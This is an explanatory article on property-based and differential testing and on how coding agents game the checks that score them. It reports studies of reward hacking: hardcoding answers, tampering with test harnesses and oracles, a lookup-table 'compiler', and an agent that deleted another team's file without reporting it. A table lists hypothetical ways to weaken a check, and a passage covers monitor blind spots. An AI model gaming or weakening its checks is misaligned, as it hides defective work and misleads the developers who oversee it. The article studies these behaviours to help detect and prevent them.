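# How Coding Agents Game Property-Based and Differential Checks

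## How do property-based and differential checks work?

Property-based testing and differential testing both check software on large numbers of machine-generated inputs. In a property-based check, a tool feeds a program random inputs and tests whether every output obeys a general rule, for instance that a sorting function returns its list in order. In a differential check, the tool feeds the same inputs to the program and to a second program that the tester trusts, then compares their outputs. Programmers have long used both methods to find bugs in compilers, databases and libraries. More recently, they have also begun to use them to score coding agents, which are large language models that run commands and edit files to complete programming tasks.

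Developers use such scores both to rank models and to train them through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a common setup in which a script runs tests on the agent's finished code and the reward depends on whether the code passes. Wrong code that passes the tests gets the same reward as correct code, so training makes the model produce more such wrong code.

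### Example tests and hardcoding

Most software tests are example tests, in which a programmer picks an input, works out the right answer and writes both down. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* gives a typical one, which checks that a sorting function turns [1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. An agent that can read this test can pass it without sorting anything by hardcoding the answer, which means writing one line of code that returns [1, 2, 3] if the input is [1, 3, 2].

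Coding agents have hardcoded answers to test cases. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents hard programming problems in a folder that also held a file of test cases. They counted an agent as hardcoding if it wrote special cases into its solution or had the solution read the answers from the file. On 145 problems whose tests matched the problem statement, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers once and Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times.

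Keeping some tests secret helps, because a solution assembled from the visible answers will probably fail the hidden tests. But someone has to write those tests and keep them hidden, and many good test suites are already public. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier code, instead generates the inputs for its optimization tasks at grading time. It uses different inputs to check correctness and to measure speed, so outputs stored during the correctness check are useless in the speed test.

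Nobody has written down the right answers for fresh inputs, so the grader needs another way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Testers call whatever makes that decision an oracle. In an example test, the oracle is a stored answer. The two main alternatives are a property and a trusted second program.

### Property-based testing, from QuickCheck to Hypothesis

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a library of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. Its users write each rule as an ordinary function that returns true or false. One of the paper's first examples is the rule that reversing a list twice should give back the original list. QuickCheck calls the function on 100 random lists and reports either that all of them passed or which list broke the rule. The idea spread to many other languages, and *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists tools for OCaml,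 Scala, Erlang and Python, among others. Most of the work on coding agents and property-based tests uses the Python tool, Hypothesis.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put the aim into one line of logic. Let f be the program, X the set of possible inputs, pre the precondition and P the property. The tester would like to know whether

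∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

or in words, whether for every input that meets the precondition, the input and the program's output together satisfy the property. X is usually far too large to go through, so the tool checks a sample.

The property P need not determine the right answer. Claessen and Hughes point out that checking an output often takes much less work than computing it, and many useful properties are checks of this kind. For example, encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original text, and sorting an already sorted list leaves it unchanged. A property can also allow many wrong answers. A sorting function that returns the empty list for every input still satisfies the property "the output is in order".

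A generator produces the inputs. Hypothesis calls generators strategies and supplies them for integers, lists and other common types. Users combine these strategies into generators for their own data. Keles and colleagues consider how inputs are generated arguably the most important factor in how well a property-based test works, because a test can't reveal a bug that none of its inputs trigger.

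Some rules hold only for inputs that meet a precondition. For example, inserting a number into a list should leave the list ordered if it was ordered to begin with. The tool throws away any generated list that fails this precondition, and each rejected input is called a discard. By default, QuickCheck tries up to 1,000 candidates to find 100 that qualify, and if it runs out, it reports how many it tested. Hypothesis also leaves discards out of its total. In an example from its documentation, a test that assumes an even integer draws roughly 200 numbers to get 100 accepted ones.

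The runner is the program that draws inputs, runs the test on each and reports pass or fail. The default of 100 inputs is a compromise between speed and thoroughness. Claessen and Hughes themselves call the number "rather arbitrary", and anyone who can edit the test's settings can change it.

### A quicksort that loses duplicates

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate property-based testing with a faulty version of quicksort, a standard sorting method. Quicksort takes one element of the list as a pivot, puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and sorts both groups in the same way. The faulty version forgets about elements equal to the pivot. In slightly different code:

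```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def quicksort(items):
    if not items:
        return []
    pivot, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    smaller = [v for v in rest if v < pivot]
    larger = [v for v in rest if v > pivot]    # bug: equal values vanish
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_quicksort(items):
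    result = quicksort(items)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))   # sorted
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(items)                 # same elements
```

The line that begins with @given attaches the generator, which here produces random lists of integers. The test checks that the output is sorted and that it has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Only the second property can catch this bug, because the faulty function returns every distinct value once, in sorted order, and so satisfies the first property on every list. Naziri and colleagues make the same observation about a quicksort that drops elements.

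Suppose the runner draws the empty list, then [3], then [5, −2, 7]. All three pass because none contains a repeat. Then it draws [4, 0, 4, 9]. The pivot is 4, the smaller group is [0], the larger group is [9], and the second 4 belongs to neither. The test fails because the output, [0, 4, 9], is sorted but one element short.

Before reporting the failure on [4, 0, 4, 9], the runner looks for a simpler input that also fails. Programmers call this shrinking. It removes the 9, and [4, 0, 4] still fails. It removes the 0, and [4, 4] still fails. Removing another element leaves [4], which passes, so the runner keeps both 4s and tries smaller numbers. Lowering only one 4 gives [0, 4], which passes, so it lowers both, and [0, 0] fails. No simpler input fails, so the programmer sees [0, 0] as the counterexample, which makes the bug almost obvious.

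Claessen and Hughes report that a user, Andy Gill, added shrinking to QuickCheck while testing a pretty-printing library. He wrote a method that returns smaller values similar to a failing one, so that QuickCheck could try those next. Every new data type then needed its own shrinking method. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) describes how Hypothesis avoids this. Hypothesis records the sequence of random choices the generator used to build the failing input, edits that sequence, and runs the generator again on the result. It prefers shorter sequences and, among those of equal length, the one that comes first in dictionary order. In the paper's example, a program crashes on lopsided trees, and Hypothesis cuts the 25 random bits behind the first failing tree to 7. Because the generator builds every reduced input, shrinking can only produce inputs that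 the generator could have built.

Hypothesis also saves the failing input in a local database and tries it first on the next run, so a programmer who fixes the quicksort finds out at once whether [0, 0] now passes. Upgrading Hypothesis or editing the test function can invalidate saved inputs, so Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* recommends writing an important input into the test itself, with a line that begins with @example. Hypothesis then runs that input every time.

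### Differential and metamorphic testing

William McKeeman developed differential testing for C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. Compilers are an especially hard case for the oracle problem, because the only way to know what a random C program should print is to trace it step by step. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) proposed giving the same generated program to several compilers and examining the cases where the results differ. Most tests show no difference and take only machine time. When one compiler's result differs from the others, a person has a likely bug to investigate.

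When a differential check scores an agent, it compares the candidate, which is the program the agent wrote, with a reference, which is the program whose output counts as correct. For the quicksort, Python's built-in sorted function is a natural reference. On [0, 0] it returns [0, 0], while the candidate returns [0]. Scoring this way requires the reference to be right, whereas McKeeman's setting did not require any one compiler to be right. The check also misses any mistake that the candidate shares with the reference.

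A differential check also needs a comparator, the rule that decides whether two outputs count as the same. Plain equality works for sorted integers but works badly for decimal arithmetic, where two correct programs can round the last digits differently, so McKeeman had his test programs print only a few significant digits. Outputs can also differ legitimately because the C standard leaves some behavior undefined. McKeeman therefore regenerated each suspicious test with extra checks inside it and discarded it if it broke the standard, which amounts to applying a precondition after the test has run.

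A differential check is a property-based check whose property P(x, f(x)) is C(f(x), g(x)), where g is the reference and C is the comparator. Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck this way to test a complicated theorem prover against a simpler one. They found three bugs, all due to unjustified assumptions about the input, and one of those assumptions was present in both programs. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) classified a random sample of 367 Hypothesis tests from open-source projects and found that comparison with a trusted implementation was the most frequent kind, at 30%.

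Metamorphic testing runs the program on two inputs that are related in a known way and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. It needs neither a reference nor a rule about single outputs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in a 1998 technical report, available online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), as a way to build new tests from ones that had already passed. The choice of relation matters a lot. Shuffling a list should not change the sorted result, and the faulty quicksort always passes that test because it loses the same duplicates in any order. Joining a list to a copy of itself should double the length of the result, and the faulty quicksort fails that test on every list except the empty one.

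### The reward and the chance of catching a bug

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the accepted inputs, those that the generator produced and the precondition let through. The reward for the program f is then

R = 1 if P(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) holds for every i from 1 to n, and R = 0 otherwise.

One failure in a hundred costs the whole reward, which sounds strict. How strict it is in practice depends on how often a random input triggers the bug. Call that probability p, and suppose that the draws are independent. A single input misses the bug with probability 1 − p. All n inputs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance that the check catches the bug is

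1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one input in a hundred triggers a bug and the run has the default length, then p = 0.01 and n = 100. The chance of missing the bug is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the check catches it about 63% of the time. During training, a program with such a bug therefore collects the full reward in more than a third of its runs. Raising the chance of detection to 95% takes 299 inputs. If the bug is ten times rarer, 100 inputs catch it less than 10% of the time. A clean run of 100 inputs rules out, with 95% confidence, only bugs that more than about 3% of inputs trigger.

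The number p depends on both the bug and the generator. The first integer generator in Claessen and Hughes' paper draws from −20 to 20. If it draws evenly, a list of five such numbers contains a repeat about 22% of the time, and ten lists expose the faulty quicksort in 92% of runs. If the numbers were drawn evenly from a range of billions, repeats would hardly ever occur, and the tests would almost never find the same bug.

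Real tools do not draw inputs quite independently. QuickCheck starts with small inputs and moves on to larger ones, so p changes during the run. According to its *API Reference*, Hypothesis fixes its random seed by default on servers that run a project's tests automatically, so a second run there repeats the same inputs and has no added chance of catching a bug. The formula is still accurate enough to show what affects the reward. A program with a bug receives an average reward of (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent can raise that average by fixing the bug, but also by making the generator avoid it, reducing n, or replacing P with something easier to satisfy.

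### Reward hacking and honest weak tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. It need not be deliberate, since training can reinforce a habit that happens to earn passes without the model forming anything like a plan to cheat. But not every wrong program that passes is an example of reward hacking. If a human tester checks the quicksort only for sorted output, and the agent's code accidentally drops duplicates, the program passes because the tester wrote a weak test. If the agent instead sees the counterexample [0, 0] and rewrites the generator so that lists never contain repeats, the program passes because the agent weakened the check, which is reward hacking.

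*The Verification Horizon* makes a similar distinction. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes. Ordinary false positives come from gaps in the tests, while in reward hacking the agent actively exploits something, such as a copy of the official fix found online. The evidence of exploitation is therefore in the record of how the agent worked and may not appear in the final code.

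Maaz and colleagues had an agent write property-based tests to find bugs in Python libraries. In one run, the agent's test passed, but on review the agent noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in a block that catches errors, so no failure could surface. When it removed the block, the test failed and revealed a real bug. This agent's job was to find bugs, so it gained nothing from a false pass. But an agent rewarded for passing could have written the same test, and a reader could not have told from the code alone which agent wrote it.

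Some solutions use a shortcut that works on most inputs, such as always returning 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues put these in a separate class of undesirable behavior that falls short of blatant reward hacking.

An agent that writes a sorting function should change only the candidate. The table lists the other parts of the check and, for each, a change that could let the faulty quicksort pass. These changes are hypothetical and chosen to fit the example.

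| Part | In the quicksort check | A change that favors the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Sorted, and same elements as the input | Keep only "sorted" |
| Generator | Random lists of integers | Draw only lists without repeats |
| Precondition | None | Discard every list that contains a repeat |
| Runner | Tests 100 accepted inputs and reports the result | Test one input, or report a pass regardless |
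| Stored failures | [0, 0], replayed at the next run | Delete the entry, so that the next run must find the bug again |
| Reference | Python's sorted function | Substitute a copy of the faulty quicksort |
| Comparator | Exact equality of the two lists | Compare them as sets, which ignore repeats |

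## Do coding agents game the checks they are scored on?

Coding agents do game the checks they are scored on. Reported rates range from under 1% of attempts to more than half, depending on the model, the task, the instructions and what the researchers count as cheating. Most of the evidence comes from fixed test suites, so it applies only indirectly to property-based checks.

### Rates by model, task and prompt

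The AI security company Gray Swan launched the newest comparison of models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also lists rates of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

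Gray Swan's tracker, however, also counts misconduct other than test gaming. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Because the tracker's overall rates include cases like this, we can't use them to estimate how often the same models would tamper with a test suite.

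Even a single model's rate of reward hacking varies widely between tasks. In June 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high; Gabor and colleagues give it as 30.4%. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also be harder and METR ran them with different supporting software. A later METR report, which MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of a task set called MirrorCode.

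Task difficulty also seems to affect how often models cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that all had honest solutions. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A low rate on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves on harder tasks.

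Instructions against cheating have had mixed effects. METR added a line to one task telling o3 not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the strictest of three prompts cut cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%, but stricter prompts increased it in four of the 22 models. Agents also cheated more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Before seeing any teammate's submission, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

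The only evidence from outside the laboratory is anecdotal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An automated classifier labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions went by without misbehavior, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

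### What agents do to pass a test suite

*The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed breakdown of behavior. The Qwen Team reviewed logs of its Qwen-Turbo model working on training tasks drawn from real bug fixes. The team had already removed later commits, which might reveal the fix, from the project histories and had cut network access where a task didn't need it. An automated review then looked for seven kinds of suspicious behavior and found all seven.

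| Behavior | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Mining the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the fix around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
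| Tampering with the test oracle | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Five of the seven behaviors were associated with below-average pass rates. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the advantage of those shortcuts. The model may also tamper mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, and tampering could then raise its chances even though the pass rate stayed low. Retrieving a copy of the solution was associated with a pass rate 12 points above average.

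The team then trained a different version of Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that read the full log of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behavior. It tested the model on three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bugs in public software projects. For the model trained without the monitor, 28.6% of attempts passed the tests but showed suspicious behavior, and another 40.2% passed cleanly. With the monitor, those figures were 0.6% and 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at the test score would have picked the model that cheated more.

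These results depend on the monitor, which both set the penalties and counted the hacks. If the model learned a trick the monitor could not detect, the monitor would count it as a clean pass. METR warns that penalizing the hacks a monitor catches also rewards the hacks it misses. The Qwen Team reviewed new attempts throughout training and added the tricks it found to the monitor's list, which reduces the risk of undetected hacks but can't rule them out.

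### How researchers detect gaming

Gabor and colleagues compared three detection methods on their programming problems. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent finished. They also checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and had a language model judge whether the solution was legitimate, given the problem and the agent's final code. People then reviewed the cases that any method flagged.

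Held-out tests were an imperfect way to detect reward hacking. Across three commercial agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacking, three used shortcuts that fit most inputs, three used a correct method that was too slow, and one missed an edge case. Another three shortcut solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every visible and held-out test. Claude Code also sometimes hardcoded only a few answers and failed the visible tests, so counting only submissions that pass those tests misses some attempts at cheating.

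Edits to test files were also an unreliable sign of gaming. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the tests in five runs, but only after its code had passed them, apparently to tidy up. In another run it removed the time limit from the test script, but its solution also passed the original script.

The language model judge did best. On problems whose tests matched the problem statement, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little to it, but their evidence for the judge is thin. They had only 12 confirmed cases to test it on, and reviewers spot-checked only some of the submissions that no method had flagged, so they may have missed hacks that fooled every method. Contest problems also have short solutions, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger codebases.

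The same study shows that bad tests can greatly increase cheating. On nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine and Claude Code on three, compared with 0.7% and 2.1% of the other problems, respectively. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large and plausible, since an honest solution had almost no chance of passing on some of them.

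Audits of the same benchmark can report cheating rates that differ by a factor of a hundred. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, whereas an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of logs. These rates have different denominators, and the audits covered different runs. NIST also cautions that its figures show what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids judges by planting loopholes in the tasks that leave a detectable trace when an agent uses them. This method reliably counts the use of planted loopholes, but it could miss an agent that finds a different one.

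### SpecBench and the held-out gap

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure gaming on much larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite that exercises each feature separately. The held-out suite combines the same features. For a database, for example, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test needs all three in a single query. If s_val is the share of visible tests that a program c passes and s_test the share of held-out tests, the reward hacking gap is

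Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c).

All the models scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap.

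In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through the existing GCC compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognized each test program, looked up the stored result and produced code that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run was ordinary software that kept the version with the best score, so it discarded the genuine compiler and made the lookup table the final answer.

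### Is a failed held-out test evidence of cheating?

Zhao and colleagues argue that a positive gap reflects gaming because the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification. But failing them shows only that the program doesn't meet the specification. Suppose the visible tests for the quicksort contain no repeated numbers, while four of ten held-out tests do. The faulty version passes all the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones, a gap of 40 points. The gap is the same whether the agent overlooked duplicates or noticed the problem and left it because no visible test would catch it.

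Combined tests are also harder to pass. If each feature works on 95% of inputs, independently of the others, a test of one feature passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs four features passes only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. A slightly buggy program would then have a gap of about 14 points between the two pass rates, even if the agent hadn't gamed the tests.

Zhao and colleagues' case studies support this reading. They found that deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the failures they describe came from features that worked alone but not together. In one case, an agent built a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, and they say it was not deliberately reward hacking. Stronger models also had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores. That fits honest failure at least as well as cheating, since weaker models are more likely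 to build parts that don't work together.

They also tested a C compiler that Claude Code had built under human supervision, independently of SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs, which it compiled instead of reporting an error. Its developers had tested it on a suite that checked only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it looks more like an ordinary gap in the tests.

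What models write about their own actions is better evidence of intent. METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked whether it followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" all ten times, though on some other tasks it reliably judged its hacks to be what the user wanted. Thaman found an explicit rationale in the reasoning of 72% of reward hacking episodes, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such text can't fully settle what a model intended, but it can rule out that the model simply missed a requirement.

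The remedy may depend on whether the agent knew. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, as expected if the agent had lacked only the information. But on the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

### Evidence from property-based and differential checks

SpecBench and the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues both use fixed tests, and neither gives agents the same task once with example tests and once with properties, which would show whether properties reduce gaming or only shift it to other methods. Fresh random inputs should defeat a lookup table like Codex's, but they don't stop an agent from editing the test harness or finding the official fix online. Agents can game differential checks too. In one of METR's examples, o3 passed a check on GPU code by returning the answer that the grader had already computed.

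One early case involved a property check. Gabor and colleagues describe how GenProg, a 2012 program that repairs code by trial and selection, had to produce a sorted list. The checker tested only whether the output was in order, and GenProg returned an empty list, which passes that test. GenProg had no language model and no representation of what its users wanted.

In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) used random inputs to look for reward hacking in Axon, a compiler that Claude Code had written under human supervision, and found none. The agent could have tailored the compiler to the small, fixed set of benchmark programs that development had relied on.

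Rinard used both a differential check and a property. The differential check ran random sequences of machine instructions on the real processor and on Axon's mathematical model of it, then compared the results. The property was that printing a random program as text and reading it back should return the same program. At first, 82% of 8,200 instruction sequences exposed a defect, and all 13.8 million printed programs failed to read back. After five repairs for the differential check and four for the property, 4,600 new sequences and 18 million new programs produced no failures.

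A compiler that had only memorized its benchmarks would have needed far more than nine repairs. Rinard concludes that the agent had left isolated bugs in otherwise general code, and reading each repair revealed no sign of cheating either. The initial results also show that a held-out gap does not always indicate reward hacking. Axon would have looked like an extreme case if judged only by its first random tests.

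This evidence comes from one compiler for a small language, and a coding agent also wrote the test scripts. Axon is also unusually hard to cheat on, because machine-checked proofs cover much of it. In a third round of tests, the agent had to fix cases where Axon's internal checker rejected an optimization. Eight of its 14 repairs changed the checker itself. That would be suspicious in an ordinary project, but here the agent also had to prove that the new checker was still sound. Another repair made the compiler abandon the optimization before the checker could reject it, which avoided the rejection without making the compiled program any faster. Rinard treats that as a reasonable engineering decision, though an agent trying only to avoid the rejection could have done the same.

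## How can a narrow input generator hide a bug?

A property can only fail on an input that the generator draws. The two properties in the quicksort test describe correct sorting completely, yet the faulty version still passes if the generator never produces a list with repeated elements. Anyone who controls the generator can therefore make a faulty program pass without changing the properties, and a reviewer who reads only the properties will find nothing wrong.

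### The chance of drawing a repeat

Suppose that a generator draws lists of k numbers, evenly and independently, from m possible values. The second number differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/m, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/m, and so on. The chance p that a list contains a repeat is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − 1/m)(1 − 2/m) … (1 − (k − 1)/m).

For five numbers drawn from ten values, the chance of no repeat is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.30, so about 70% of lists contain a repeat. When the number of values, m, is much larger than the list length, k, the chance of a repeat, p, is close to k(k − 1)/2m, which is the number of pairs in the list divided by the number of values. Five numbers form ten pairs, so with a billion values p is about one in 100 million.

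The table puts these values of p into the detection formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with the default n = 100.

| Possible values | Lists of five with a repeat | Chance that 100 lists catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Any number, repeats forbidden | None | 0 |

Suppose a bug appears only when a list contains a repeated value, and the generator produces random five-element lists. If the elements are drawn from ten values, five lists have a 99.7% chance of catching the bug. If they are drawn from a billion values, a 95% chance takes about 300 million lists. If the generator forbids repeats, no number of lists will catch it. In Hypothesis, one extra argument forbids repeats: `st.lists(st.integers(), unique=True)`.

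Widening the range from ten values to a billion makes the test almost useless against this bug, although it would help catch a bug that only large numbers trigger. A generator's usefulness depends on how often it produces the inputs that trigger a bug, and a wide range can miss those inputs almost as often as a narrow one.

### Domain and distribution

Real tools do not draw numbers evenly. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* distinguishes a generator's domain, the set of inputs it can produce, from its distribution, how often it produces each one. Users choose the domain, but Hypothesis sets the distribution, which its developers tune to find failures quickly. For integers, it favors the ends of the range and mixes short and long numbers. It also copies parts of earlier inputs into new ones, because some bugs appear only when two values are equal, and independent draws would almost never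 match. An unrestricted list of integers therefore contains repeats far more often than the calculation for a billion values suggests.

This tuning can't produce values outside the domain, so it can't counteract `unique=True`. It does make some tampering easier to see, because an agent that wants to keep repeats out of a Hypothesis test normally has to write the restriction into the test, where a reviewer can read it. Some other libraries let users set how often each kind of value appears, so an agent could leave repeats possible but make them extremely rare. This is a possible tactic, not an observed one. Hypothesis withholds such controls partly because users could weaken their tests without knowing it.

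### Why a restriction can look reasonable

Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference* lists many options that restrict a generator, and most have honest uses. The bugs in the table are hypothetical.

| What the generator restricts | Example | Honest reason | Bug it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value range | Integers from 1 to 1,000 | Large inputs run slowly | Wrong answer at zero |
| Size | Lists of at most five elements | Failures are easier to read | Error when a buffer fills up |
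| Type | Only ordinary dictionaries | Most callers pass these | Failure on a related type |
| Special values | No NaN, the "not a number" value | NaN does not equal itself, so correct code can fail an equality check | NaN silently becomes zero |
| Relations between fields | Unique customer numbers | A database should enforce this | Data loss when two numbers match |
| Length of operation sequences | Five steps instead of 50 | The test runs faster | Cache that fails only when full |

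A generator can hide a bug through a restriction that seems harmless, such as excluding local times that never occur. When clocks go forward in spring, an hour of local time is skipped. Hypothesis generates times in that hour by default because malformed timestamps are a common source of bugs. Setting `allow_imaginary=False` excludes them.

Speed is also a real concern. When Hypothesis tests sequences of operations, it runs up to 50 steps in each of 100 test cases, or up to 5,000 steps in total. But its documentation recommends limiting inputs only after a substantial slowdown, and says users can lower the number of test cases instead. Running fewer cases makes a bug less likely to turn up, but restricting the inputs can make it impossible to find.

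Some restrictions on a generator are necessary. Naziri and colleagues describe a function in JAX, a machine learning library, that averages numbers over groups of devices. Its input must put every device in exactly one group, which a random list of lists rarely does. The agent writing the test therefore built a generator that gave each device a group label and collected the devices with the same label. A reviewer can't reject every custom generator, and has to work out which valid inputs each one leaves out.

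The agent in that study followed a prompt called Agentic-PBT, which tells it to prefer missing some valid inputs over generating invalid ones. If the agent judges a failure to be a false alarm, it changes the generator or the property and reruns the test. This makes sense for an agent that hunts bugs, since a failure on an input the program was never meant to handle wastes the maintainers' time. But an agent trying to get the faulty quicksort past its test could take the same steps, dismissing the failure on [0, 0] as a false alarm. To tell a legitimate restriction from gaming, a reviewer has to check whether the documentation or the calling code supports it.

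### Edge cases that models miss

Models also write narrow generators when there is no incentive to do so. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 short programming exercises from HumanEval whose official solutions fail on edge cases. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote property-based tests and example tests for each solution. Each kind of test found 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they found 13.

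Several of the misses came directly from the generator:

- One function picks between two values depending on whether n is prime, and goes wrong when n is zero or negative. Every property-based test drew n from 1 upward. The example tests tried 0, −1 and −7 and found the bug.
- Another function replaces spaces with underscores and mishandles two trailing spaces, which the text generator never produced.
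- Two more bugs needed very large integers, but the property-based tests stopped at 1,000 and the example tests at 1,024.

Range also explains why the property-based test for a Fibonacci function exposed how slow the function was. The test went up to n = 100 and ran out of time, while the example tests stopped at 35. With only 16 problems and one model, the study can't show that either kind of test is better. It does show that a property-based test can miss a case as ordinary as zero, which a short list of examples would have covered.

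Naziri and colleagues found a similar weakness on larger programs. They measured branch coverage, the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests reach. On two compilers and the database PostgreSQL, Agentic-PBT reached 73% to 85% of the coverage of the best specialized tool. On PyTorch, a machine learning library, it achieved higher coverage than the specialized tools. A test that reaches buggy code may still fail to detect the bug.

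### PBT-Bench

Jing and colleagues built PBT-Bench to measure how well agents write properties and generators. Its 100 problems are based on 40 real Python libraries. A language model proposed bugs, and the researchers reviewed them and injected 365. The libraries' own tests miss all of them. The agent receives the faulty library, its documentation and the existing tests, and must write new tests that expose the bugs.

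The researchers sorted the bugs into three levels by what an input must do to trigger them. Recall is the share of bugs an agent finds. The table gives average recall for the first eight models they tested, with prompts that mentioned property-based testing and prompts that didn't.

| Level | Bugs | What triggers the bug | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 87 | At most one special condition, such as a value range | 66% |
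| L2 | 184 | Several conditions at once | 60% |
| L3 | 94 | A sequence of calls, or a comparison of several runs | 51% |

For each bug, the grader runs every test function on the faulty library, repairs only that bug, and runs the functions again. The agent gets credit if at least one function fails before the repair and passes after it, so a test that always fails gets no credit.

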